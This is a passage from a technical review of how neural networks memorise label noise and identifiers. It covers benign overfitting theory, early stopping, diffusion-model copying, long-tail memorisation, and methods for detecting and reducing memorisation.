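In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a true identifier. They gave each clinical case report a unique patient code, such as ZYRA-4927. The model had to produce the diagnosis from a prompt containing both the case and the code. They then removed the case and asked for the diagnosis from the code alone. A model can answer reliably only if it has memorised which patient had which disease.

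To measure memorisation, they split the data in half and trained a model on each half. For each token of the answer, they took the log-probability under the model that had trained on the record and subtracted the log-probability under the other model. Anything that models can learn from both halves raises both probabilities and cancels out. Averaged over all the tokens the models train on, the difference equals the gap between test loss and training loss.

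Memorisation kept growing after the validation loss reached its minimum, and levelled off after about ten times as many epochs as the minimum took to reach. It was greater with small training sets and high learning rates. Stopping training at the minimum prevented much of the memorisation, but not all of it. Model size had no consistent effect on memorisation at the minimum.

A second dataset varied how hard the rule was to learn. Each synthetic job application contained an applicant's name and number, along with six details that determined a "portal number" through a hidden rule. The applications were the same throughout, but the rule ranged from a small lookup table to a complicated formula. The models learned the easiest rule within a few epochs and had memorised almost nothing by the validation minimum. They never learned the harder rules, and instead tied each portal number to the applicant's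 name and number.

This is the clearest evidence from language models on what happens when a fully predictive pattern is available. All the rules predict every answer exactly, and the identifiers are equally available in each case, so the difference comes from whether the model can learn the rule. This agrees with the bound of Bombari and Mondelli, in which the noise stored for an example depends on the error the model would otherwise make. A fully predictive pattern is therefore not enough by itself to prevent memorisation, because a pattern the network can't find leaves as much error as having no pattern.

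Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also mixed in a few applications with a question about the applicant's favourite number. The answer was random and appeared nowhere in the text, so the models could only memorise it. They memorised such answers more strongly when these applications were rare among easy examples. Early stopping helps least with such cases, because the overall validation loss barely reflects a handful of unusual records.

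A model that can give a patient's diagnosis from the code alone has linked the two, but this doesn't show that the code affects its answer when it is also given a case. To test that, one could give the model a new patient's case with the code of a training patient who had a different disease, and count how often it names the training patient's disease. None of these studies did so, and it seems no one has yet tested this directly in language models.

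## Does memorising noise always damage generalisation?

In the averaging example, where every label was correct, a classifier could store a lot of noise and still classify new examples well. Wrong labels are a harder test, because a model that fits them has to store something false. Even then, a model can sometimes fit every label exactly and lose almost no accuracy on new data.

### Hiding label noise in linear regression

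Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when memorising noise does little damage in a model that predicts a number, such as a price, from a weighted sum of its inputs. Even the best possible weights miss each training label by a random error with variance σ². With more inputs than examples, many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly, errors included. The paper studies the shortest of these vectors, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

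Suppose there are 1,000 training examples whose inputs have variance 1 in each of ten major directions and variance 0.00001 in each of a million minor ones. The minor part of an input has a squared length of about 10, but its inner product with the minor part of another input is typically about 0.01. The minor directions therefore identify each example almost perfectly, as noise pixels do.

In the ten major directions, the shortest exact fit is almost the same as ridge regression with a penalty of 10 on the squared length of the weights. Ridge regression would leave an error on each training label, and the model stores these errors in the minor directions. The stored errors make the prediction on each training example match its label exactly, but they shift the prediction on a new example by only about 3% of σ.

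The table shows the extra squared error on new examples for different numbers of minor directions, keeping their total variance at 10.

| Minor directions | From estimating the ten major weights | From stored label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 0.01σ² | about 0.1σ² |
| 100,000 | about 0.01σ² | about 0.01σ² |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.01σ² | about 0.001σ² |

For the general result, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs in each direction. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after removing the k largest:

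- r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}
- R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. They are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n, the number of examples. In the example, k* is 10, the number of major directions. Up to constant factors, fitting the label noise then adds

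σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the squared error. Overfitting is benign if, as n grows,

r₀/n → 0,  k*/n → 0  and  n/R_{k*} → 0.

The total variance must be small compared with n times the largest single variance, the number of major directions must be small compared with n, and n must be small compared with the effective number of minor directions. In the example, these three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001.

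The first condition limits how much the weights on the real pattern shrink. If the total variance of the minor directions were 1,000 instead of 10, these directions would act like a ridge penalty of 1,000 and halve the major weights.

These conditions are quite restrictive when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and fixed variances, because the variances must fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. They are easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than n. Even if the variances fall exponentially, adding a little independent noise to every input can make overfitting benign. The total added variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small. Noise in the inputs can therefore limit the damage from noise in the labels, because the model can use it to fit the errors in the labels.

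The result depends on measuring the weights by their Euclidean length. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) proves that benign overfitting also occurs under some other measures, but for some of them the answer can differ greatly between normally distributed and other inputs.

### Simple patterns before noise

The theory of linear regression describes the end of training, when the model has fitted every training example. Arpit and colleagues provided the first clear evidence of the order in which deep networks fit patterns and noise during training. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

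They also estimated the complexity of the networks' decision boundaries by measuring the share of images whose predicted class would flip after a tiny change to the pixels. This share rose sharply as the networks went from fitting real data to fitting noise. Dropout considerably slowed the fitting of random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real data.

Arpit and colleagues found that the best validation accuracy on MNIST required a larger network when some of the training examples were noise than when all of them were real. They suggest that spare capacity lets a network fit noise examples without disturbing what it has learned from the real ones. This agrees with the linear theory, in which stored errors do less harm when there are more minor directions. However, they found no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

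Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite for shortcuts, where larger networks did worse on new examples where the shortcut fails. The likely reason is that a network that memorises such exceptions separately doesn't use them to correct the shortcut, even though they are correctly labelled and are the best evidence that it is wrong. A randomly labelled image contains nothing worth learning, so it is best memorised separately.

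### Diffusion models generalise first and copy later

Diffusion models show the same order on a larger scale. They generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, developers add noise to real images and have a network predict the added noise, which is part of the method and not a feature of the data. For a finite training set, the network with the lowest possible training loss would only reproduce training images. A model that generates new images must therefore not have reached that minimum, either because it was too small or because training stopped first.

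Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 updates, regardless of the number of faces, while copies appeared after about 300 updates per training face. By these figures, with about 330 faces, copying would begin just as quality levels off. With 3,300 faces, it would begin only after about a million updates, leaving a long period when the model generates good new images.

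This delay was still proportional to the number of faces when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every update, so that each face came up equally often in every run. The delay therefore isn't simply a result of using batches of a fixed size, with which each face comes up less often in a larger training set.

A simple explanation is that each update averages over all n faces, so the details of one face contribute only 1/n of it, like the noise vectors in the averaging example. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, make this argument more carefully for kernel regression, a simplified model of a network. The part of the solution that depends on the whole distribution takes a fixed time to learn, while the pull towards individual training images takes time at least proportional to n.

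Favero and colleagues also trained much larger networks, with about half a billion parameters, on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. At the end of training, copies made up 1% of the generated images for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest set just as memorisation began, the model generated no copies and image quality was highest. Text models trained on short passages from Wikipedia behaved the same way.

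In another experiment, two networks trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces generated images from the same starting noise. Early in training, their images were nearly identical, so what they had learned could not have depended on individual faces. Later, each network's images came to resemble its own training set.

A model can also generalise on one part of its data while memorising another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a small denoising network with one hidden layer. It stored the faces themselves in its weights when trained on five faces, but stored their general statistics when trained on 10,000. Their theory implies that if some kinds of image are common in the training data and others are scarce, the network generalises on the common ones and memorises the scarce ones.

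### What stopping early can and cannot do

If a network learns the pattern first, stopping training when the validation loss begins to rise will keep most of the pattern and little of the noise. In the diffusion results, the right stopping time grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so a time chosen on a small sample would be too short for the full data.

Stopping training early can leave a model without the parts of the pattern that are slow to learn. Favero and colleagues trained a model on strings from an artificial grammar with rules nested several levels deep. With moderate amounts of data, the model had learned only the lowest levels when it began to memorise. Stopping then would have prevented copying but left the model without the deeper rules. With more data, it learned the whole grammar before it began to memorise.

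Early stopping doesn't help when the easy pattern is a shortcut. Networks first learn whatever reduces the loss fastest, whether or not it holds in other settings. Suppose training on the cows and camels stops after the model has learned the background but before it has memorised the exceptions. The model gets about 90% of both training and validation pictures right. Further training would raise training accuracy to 100% by memorising noise, but leave validation accuracy near 90%. The model misclassifies new cows on sand whether or not training continues.

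Stopping training early can even do harm. In Bayat and colleagues' simulation without noise features, the model began to rely on the core feature only late in training. An ordinary validation set would do little to reveal this problem.

### The case for memorising rare examples

Feldman argues that some memorisation is necessary for the best accuracy. In this theory, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long-tailed distribution. Many of the rare ones appear only once in the training set.

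From one example, a learner can't tell how rare its subpopulation is. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the data, new members will probably turn up in testing, and the label is worth remembering. If it is far rarer than that, remembering the label is useless but costs almost nothing. A learner that ignores all such examples therefore loses accuracy. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong),

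where

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1−α)^(n−1)]

and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appears exactly once in n examples. In one calculation there are 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. τ₁ is then about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A model that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable, which is about 15% for ten equally common classes.

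The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one from its subpopulation, its recorded label is the best guess available, so a learner should memorise it even though it may be wrong. If the subpopulation has many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

Memorising an example helps generalisation only if what the model predicts for it carries over to other members of the same subpopulation, a condition Feldman calls coupling. Storing pixel noise does not meet this condition. A network that stores what a camel looks like from above will recognise the next one, whereas storing the sensor grain of that picture fits the same label but doesn't help with the next picture, which has different grain. Feldman's theory also assumes that many labels cannot be predicted from the rest of the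 data, so it gives no reason to memorise when the model can learn a fully predictive pattern.

It is hard to stop a network from memorising noise without also stopping it from memorising useful examples. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare subpopulations are statistically indistinguishable during training. Methods that limit memorisation therefore tend to reduce accuracy. Feldman cites image classifiers trained with a privacy guarantee that prevents them from memorising single labels. Their accuracy was 98% on MNIST, against 99.2% for the same models without the guarantee, and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, against 92.8%. Some of the gap may come from the randomness that private training adds, rather than from the loss of memorisation.

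*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) concludes that experiments on images and language support the theory, but warns that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory to new combinations of features that were each rare in training.

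### Learning a rule and storing facts

People want models to recall facts that can only be memorised, such as the capital of France. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, by Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, studies when one model can both memorise such facts and learn a rule. Each input is a list of d random numbers. For most training examples, the label follows the rule, which is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. For the remaining share ε, a coin toss sets the label, which stands for a fact. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random.

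Two error rates measure the result. The rule error is the share of new inputs on which the model breaks the rule, and the fact error is the share of coin-toss labels it gets wrong when tested again on those training inputs. The facts are no different from label noise to the learner, and the problem differs from the usual one only in that recalling them counts as a success.

A linear model has to trade error on the rule against error on the facts. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would get half of the facts wrong. Weakening the penalty on the weights lets the model fit more facts, but it distorts the rule because the model uses the same weights for both. No strength of penalty makes both errors low.

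Kernel regression can do better. It predicts a label by comparing an input with every training input, using a similarity function K(ρ), where ρ is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random inputs in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so only the behaviour of K near 0 and at 1 matters. Two numbers summarise it:

- μ₁² = K′(0), the slope of the similarity function near zero. It lets examples pool their evidence about the rule.
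- μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0), the extra similarity that an input has only with itself. It lets the model store one label with little effect on other inputs.

As with the minor directions in linear regression, the extra self-similarity acts like a penalty when the model learns the rule. For squared loss and an explicit penalty λ, the formula that Farné and colleagues derive can be rearranged to show that the rule error is lowest when

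(λ + μ⋆²)/μ₁² = π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1.

The right-hand side is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts. The table shows how much of this value comes from each kernel itself. The erf and ReLU kernels correspond to very wide networks with those activation functions and fixed random hidden weights.

| Kernel | Supplied by self-similarity, μ⋆²/μ₁² | Explicit penalty still needed, λ/μ₁² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.94 |
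| erf | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Ideal kernel | 0.94 | 0 |

An explicit penalty keeps the model from fitting the labels exactly, so it loses some facts. With squared loss, the ideal kernel needs no penalty to recall every fact and reach the lowest rule error possible for any of these kernels. With about 2.2 examples per dimension, that error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. A kernel with too much self-similarity recalls every fact but learns the rule less well, and no positive penalty can correct this. With hinge loss, no kernel achieves exactly both the best recall and the lowest rule error, though some come close.

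With squared loss, quadrupling the data only halves the rule error, whatever the kernel, while the best possible method would cut it to a quarter. It is not known whether any network can learn the rule at that faster rate and still recall all the facts.

Farné and colleagues also tested trained networks on CIFAR-10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 automobiles, out of 6,144 training images. They trained each network, froze its features and refitted the last layer with different penalties. With untrained random features, the version most accurate on cats and dogs failed to reproduce a substantial share of the automobile labels. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the most accurate version still reproduced all of them.

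This result is encouraging, but the task is easier than the one in the theoretical model because automobiles look very different from cats and dogs. A network can first recognise an automobile and then recall its label. A stricter test would require the network to recall that one particular cat is labelled "dog".

### A rule with a gadget attached

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove any dependence these results might have on gradient descent or a suitable kernel. They choose a network completely at random from all those of a given size that fit the training data. Nobody could train a network this way, but it shows what the architecture alone contributes.

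Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can express the true rule, and the random network has width W and depth D. Madhow and Wang prove that the random network's error on new data is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the small network has width 5 and depth 3, and the random network has width 100 and depth 10, wdWD is 15,000, although the random network has about 100,000 weights.

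The proof relies on counting the ways the large network can contain the small one. One group of units copies the small network, and each of its weights can vary slightly. The remaining units have strongly negative biases, so they output zero, and their outgoing weights can take any value. As a result, large networks that follow the rule far outnumber those that fit the training data but do badly on other inputs.

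When some labels are wrong, the small network no longer fits the data. Madhow and Wang add a memorisation gadget, an extra set of units that adds a narrow spike at each mislabelled training point and zero at every other training point. A single input coordinate can serve as the identifier that picks out the mislabelled points. The combined network fits all the labels and departs from the rule only near those points. By the same counting argument, a random network that fits m wrong labels has an error of at most about W(wD + m)d/n.

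The gadget exists only in the proof, and there is no reason to expect a trained network to contain one. The guarantee is also weak when a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, because the error bound is then at least of order Wε, where W is the width. With a width of 100 and 1% wrong labels, Wε is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem is more informative when the share of wrong labels shrinks to zero as n grows. Madhow and Wang note that in experiments, networks that fit noisy labels usually perform somewhat worse than the best possible, which researchers call tempered overfitting.

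### Features that do harm only when the data change

So far, new examples have come from the same source as the training examples. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, show that a network can do well on such examples and still learn features unrelated to the label that harm its predictions when the source changes. In their model, the core features predict every label. The background features are independent of the label and perpendicular to the core features, so they can't serve as shortcuts. The network also receives fresh examples at every step, so it can't be memorising single ones.

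A two-layer ReLU network provably learns background features even when they appear in both classes. During training, many hidden units come to respond to one class and output zero for the other. The background features in the theoretical model are always positive in training, like the brightness of a daylight photograph. When a unit responds to an example of its own class, the update strengthens its weights on every feature in that example, including the background. Examples of the other class would cancel this increase, but they don't change the unit's weights because its output for them is zero. In a linear network, every unit responds to both classes, so the updates cancel and the background weights stay near zero.

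The contamination does no damage on new data of the same kind. Suppose the core feature contributes 1 to a unit's response and the background contributes 1.2. The unit responds strongly to its own class, and the network classifies correctly. If the background changes sign, the total becomes −0.2 and the unit stops responding, although the core feature is as clear as before. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss on ordinary test data becomes close to zero, while the loss stays substantial when the background changes this way.

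The mechanism works only if the background features have a non-zero average, as these do. Random noise that is positive as often as negative would mostly cancel out, even within one class. Contamination is therefore a separate problem from memorising identifiers, though in both cases the network stores something unrelated to the label while a fully predictive pattern is available.

The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP, an image model that stays unusually accurate when conditions change. The copies did about as well as CLIP on ordinary test images, but on changed versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard models and CLIP. Shortcuts already present in CLIP's representations can't explain this shortfall, since they would affect CLIP too. But the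 copies might have learned new shortcuts, by predicting CLIP's representation of an object from the background that usually goes with it.

In a more controlled test, researchers added a border of red pixels, unrelated to the label, to CIFAR-10 images. When visualised, the features of a network trained on these images differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the originals. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on varied data keeps such features but makes the network represent them more linearly, so that they interfere less with the core features. Their evidence is still preliminary.

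## How can noise memorisation be detected and reduced?

Training accuracy doesn't show whether a network has memorised noise, so detecting it requires a separate test. Most of these tests leave out or alter examples and check whether the network's answers change.

### Leaving an example out

Feldman's memorisation score is the probability that a network gets an example right after training on the whole set, minus the probability that it does so when the example is left out. Estimating the probability without the example to within 0.1 takes about 100 training runs per example, or five million runs for a dataset of 50,000.

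Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced the computation this takes by training each network on a random 70% of the data and using the same networks to score every example. Each example is missing from about 30% of the networks. Its estimated score is the share of networks trained on it that classify it correctly, minus the same share for networks not trained on it. With t networks, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 1/(0.3t) + 1/(0.7t), plus a negligible term. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, so the root mean squared error is at most about 0.035 for the first two datasets and 0.05 for ImageNet.

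On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Many of the memorised images had therefore helped the networks classify test images. Feldman and Zhang found both unusual and mislabelled pictures among the high-scoring images.

The same networks can also be used to measure whether training on one image raises accuracy on a particular test image. Stored pixel noise should have no such effect. ImageNet had 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on a test image of the same class. *SoK* uses this influence on test images to separate useful rare examples from useless ones, because training on either kind greatly raises accuracy on the example itself. But a test set may contain no image similar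 to a rare training image, so a lack of influence doesn't prove that the network stored noise.

The score can also miss identifiers that several examples share. If a patient has 100 recordings in the training set, leaving one out changes little, because the other 99 still link the patient to the diagnosis. Every recording could score near zero in a network that only recognises patients. Detecting this requires leaving out all of a patient's recordings together. Duplicates cause a milder version of the problem. If each subset contains 70% of the training data, a memorised image with one exact copy would score about 0.3 instead of 1, because the copy is in most of the subsets that lack the original.

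One estimate that needs less compute trains a single network on all the data, then retrains only its last layer on the subsets. It failed completely to find memorised examples. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, which here had already been trained on every example.

*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) applied the subset method to training sets with 10% wrong labels, measuring the change in all the predicted probabilities instead of counting right answers. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using the average and spread of that output over the current batch. The mislabelled examples had consistently high scores in networks with batch normalisation and more varied scores in networks without it. Hartley and Tsaftaris had found the same tendency with planted letters.

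### Slightly altered copies of the training set

Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test that needs only one trained network. It is a forerunner of the subject-wise permutation test for medical data, and has five steps:

1. Train the network as usual on the real labels.
2. Make a copy of each training image with 5% or 10% of its pixels shuffled. The copies form a shared-structure validation set, because they keep most of what the class has in common and most of what is peculiar to each image.
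3. Run the originals and the copies through the network and record the outputs of its last hidden layer.
4. Train a simple classifier on the recorded outputs for the originals, with the real labels, and measure its accuracy on the copies.
5. Repeat step 4 many times with shuffled labels.

As in the medical test, a classifier can predict shuffled labels only by recognising individuals, which here are images. The possible results for two equally common classes are as follows.

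| | Real labels predicted much better than shuffled ones | Real labels predicted no better |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels predicted above 50% | learned and memorised | memorised only |
| Shuffled labels predicted at about 50% | learned only | neither |

Chaibub Neto trained small networks to tell pullovers from coats using 2,000 Fashion-MNIST images. All of them had both learned and memorised, according to this test. Dropout reduced memorisation, as did adding layers to the fully connected networks. Using five times as many images reduced it slightly. In most networks, memorisation rose over the first few hundred epochs and then fell over the following thousands. The convolutional networks seemed to memorise more than the fully connected ones but did better on new images.

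A second experiment replaced every image with Gaussian noise and kept the labels. This left no pattern to learn, and accuracy on fresh noise stayed at about 50%. But the simple classifier predicted the real labels of the copies far better than the shuffled ones, so the test result was again "learned and memorised". Chaibub Neto takes this as a surprising sign that networks can learn from pure noise.

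A good test result with the real labels more likely shows only that the network has encoded them. Any network that fits its training labels sorts the training inputs by label in its last layers, whether it uses a core feature or noise, and the simple classifier picks up this sorting. The same doubt applies to the fall in memorisation late in training. The last hidden layer may keep fewer details that distinguish images of one class, while the weights that tie each noise pattern to its label remain in place. The networks trained on pure noise with dropout could only memorise, yet they eventually seemed to "forget" what they had memorised and keep what they had "learned".

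The test therefore needs to be used alongside an ordinary validation set. Its results also depend on how many pixels were shuffled, so Chaibub Neto recommends using it to compare networks, not to measure how much a single network has memorised.

### Taking a feature away and training again

If a feature raises training accuracy but not test accuracy, the network is using it in a way that doesn't carry over to new examples. *Anatomy of a failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) used this to diagnose networks that look for prostate tumours in images of tissue. Networks trained on infrared images had a test accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 83.9% for those trained on ordinary colour images of the same tissue after staining. The infrared images did contain the necessary information, since classifiers reached 83.2% when trained on artificial stained images that another network had generated from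 them.

Oh and colleagues then removed all spatial detail from the infrared images, leaving one average spectrum per image, and retrained the networks. Test accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, but training accuracy fell by about five. The networks had used tissue shapes and textures almost entirely to fit the training images. This method needs far fewer training runs than computing leave-one-out scores, but the researcher has to guess which feature to remove. It also can't show whether the removed details identified single images or whole patients.

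### Making identifiers less useful

The simplest remedies change the data to make memorising harder. In the linear example with a shortcut, C = 1/B² + 4k/d measured how large the weights must be to fit the data with only the shortcut and noise, where B is the size of the shortcut, k the number of exceptions and d the number of noise inputs. The core feature supplies half the margin when C reaches 1. With B = 10 and d = 10,000, this takes about 2,500 exceptions. The training set would need 2.5 million examples if one in a thousand is an exception, but only 25,000 if one in ten is. Collecting more exceptions, such as cows on beaches, therefore helps much more than collecting more typical examples, such as cows on grass.

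Training can also add random noise to the inputs, drawn afresh on every pass, because noise drawn once and kept would only give each example another identifier. This is of limited use against identifiers made of many weak parts. In the same example with 20 exceptions, the stored noise adds about 2.4 to an exception's margin, and the noise weights have a length of about 0.11. Fresh noise as strong as the original would shift that margin by only about 0.11, so the network could still recognise the example easily. A single identifying field is much easier to disrupt, because training can hide it or replace it at random. Embedding regularisers for click models similarly weaken what the model has stored about rare IDs.

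### Slowing the noise down

Changing the training method can also make the network learn noise more slowly than the core feature. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then applies the gradient computed there to the original weights. *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analysed SAM in the two-patch model with ordinary ReLU.

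If a filter responds to the noise of an example of its own class in the current batch, the short move that SAM makes before computing its update gradient turns that response negative. The ReLU's slope is then zero, so the filter learns nothing about that noise in this step. The filter still learns the core feature, because the core patch is μ for one class and −μ for the other, and a filter always responds to one of them. With noise of variance 1 and a fixed number of examples, stochastic gradient descent needs a core vector whose length grows as d^(1/4). After a first phase of SAM, a length that hardly depends on d is enough. Each SAM step computes two gradients instead of one.

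Label-noise gradient descent avoids the second gradient. At every step it flips each training label with a small probability p, independently of earlier steps. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied it in the two-patch model with squared ReLU, for signal-to-noise ratios below about 1/√n and at least about n² dimensions. They proved that

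- ordinary gradient descent brings the training loss as close to zero as desired but misclassifies at least 24% of new examples;
- with label flips, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²), where C is a constant.

Label flips limit memorisation by pushing an example's noise coefficient back down. If the example has margin m, its true label pushes the coefficient up with strength 1/(1 + exp(m)), and a flipped label pushes it down with strength 1/(1 + exp(−m)). When the example is already well fitted, the upward push is small and the downward push is close to 1. With a flip probability of p = 0.1, the two balance on average at m = log 9, or about 2.2, so the stored noise stops growing near that point.

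Huang and colleagues prove that the core feature keeps growing while the noise coefficients hold steady, and a rough argument suggests why. With squared ReLU, each push changes a coefficient in proportion to its current size. A coefficient that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up 1% lower, so a noise coefficient can hold steady only if its upward pushes slightly outweigh the downward ones. The core feature receives the average of the pushes from all the examples, so it gets this small surplus without the large swings that offset it in the noise coefficients. By this argument, the benefit should be smaller when the steps are very small.

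In the paper's simulation, with 200 examples in 2,000 dimensions, flipping 10% of the labels at each step kept the training loss around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. Ordinary gradient descent fitted the training set but did poorly on new data. The dimension was far below n², so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the theorem's exact conditions. Label flips also helped a VGG-16 network on part of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the fine detail of the images, and helped more as the noise got stronger. In the theory, however, the method takes longer to reach good test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent takes to fit the training set.

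### Batch size and weight decay

Adam, the optimiser that made the click models more prone to overfitting, rescales each weight's updates so that all the weights move at a similar speed. This removes the advantage the core feature gets from its larger gradient. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* that the outcome in a version of the two-patch model depends on the batch size. If each batch contains a fixed share of the training set, Adam fits every training example but does no better than guessing on new ones, even with weight decay. With sufficiently small batches and suitable weight decay, it fits the training set and has a test error near zero.

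With small batches, the core feature appears in every update, but one example's noise appears only once per epoch. In between, that noise fades from Adam's running averages, and weight decay shrinks what the network stored of it. The failure with large batches comes partly from the data model, in which each noise patch also contains a faint copy of the core feature with its sign reversed. A network that fits the noise patches learns this reversed copy.

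On CIFAR-10, two standard image networks had much higher test error once the batch size passed a certain point. With batches of 16, Adam's error rose sharply when the weight decay exceeded 0.05. AdamW, a variant that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, could use a weight decay of 0.5 without this rise. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why some modern image networks do well with large batches.

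Weight decay can also help after a network has memorised its training set. In grokking, a network fits the training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) shows that for squared loss, weight decay prevents an exact fit, and the small remaining error keeps the network learning useful features. The delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, which the paper confirms on modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) with 84 × 90 combinations of the two settings. Too much weight decay prevents the network from fitting the data.

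None of these theories includes a shortcut. When there is one, a preference for short weight vectors can favour the wrong solution. In the linear example, fitting the data with the shortcut and a little noise took much less weight than fitting it with the core feature. Puli and colleagues found that models still relied on the shortcut when they penalised the length of the weights. Strong weight decay can still help by keeping a large network from interpolating the training data. Sagawa and colleagues found that it reduced the worst-group error of large models but increased their average error.

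### Why extra weight on exceptions stops working

Multiplying the loss on the exceptions to a shortcut, say by 100, helps small models, as described earlier. For a large margin m, the log-loss is about exp(−m), and 100·exp(−m) is about exp(−(m − 4.6)), so a weighted exception is treated like an unweighted one whose margin is 4.6 lower. A model that can interpolate, however, makes up the 4.6 by storing more of the exceptions' noise. As all the margins continue to grow, this fixed difference matters less and less, and the weights end up pointing in the same direction as without the weighting.

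Removing ordinary examples changes the solution a network learns. Sagawa and colleagues discarded them at random until every combination of label and shortcut was equally common, so that the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This left only 3.4% of the CelebA training images and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images with extra weight on small groups. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. After the removal, large networks did better than small ones both on the worst group and on average.

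Subsampling needs group labels for the training data and enough exceptions to learn from. In the linear example with 20 exceptions, it would leave 40 examples and 10,000 noise inputs. The shortcut would no longer help the max-margin solution, but that solution would get nearly all its margin by memorising noise and do little better than guessing on new examples.

### Margin control

Puli and colleagues change the loss so that it penalises margins that are too large. They propose four versions, written here with m for the margin and ℓ(m) for the log-loss.

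| Name | Loss |
|---|---|
| σ-damp | ℓ(m·(1 − σ(m/T))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) |
| σ-stitch | ℓ(m) up to a threshold u, and ℓ(2u − m) beyond it |
| marg-log | ℓ(m) + λ·log(1 + m²) |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λ·m² |

The settings T, u and λ determine the preferred margin. For σ-damp with T = 1 and spectral decoupling with λ = 0.1, the losses at several margins are as follows.

| Margin | Log-loss | σ-damp | Spectral decoupling |
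|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.69 | 10.0 |

Both new losses are lowest at a margin a little above 1. A model that relies on the background gives ordinary pictures larger margins than exceptions. Under these losses, the ordinary pictures then reduce the background weight, whereas under the log-loss they would keep increasing it, but by less and less. Random label flips have a related effect, because averaging the log-loss over the flips gives ℓ(m) + p·m, which is also lowest at a finite margin.

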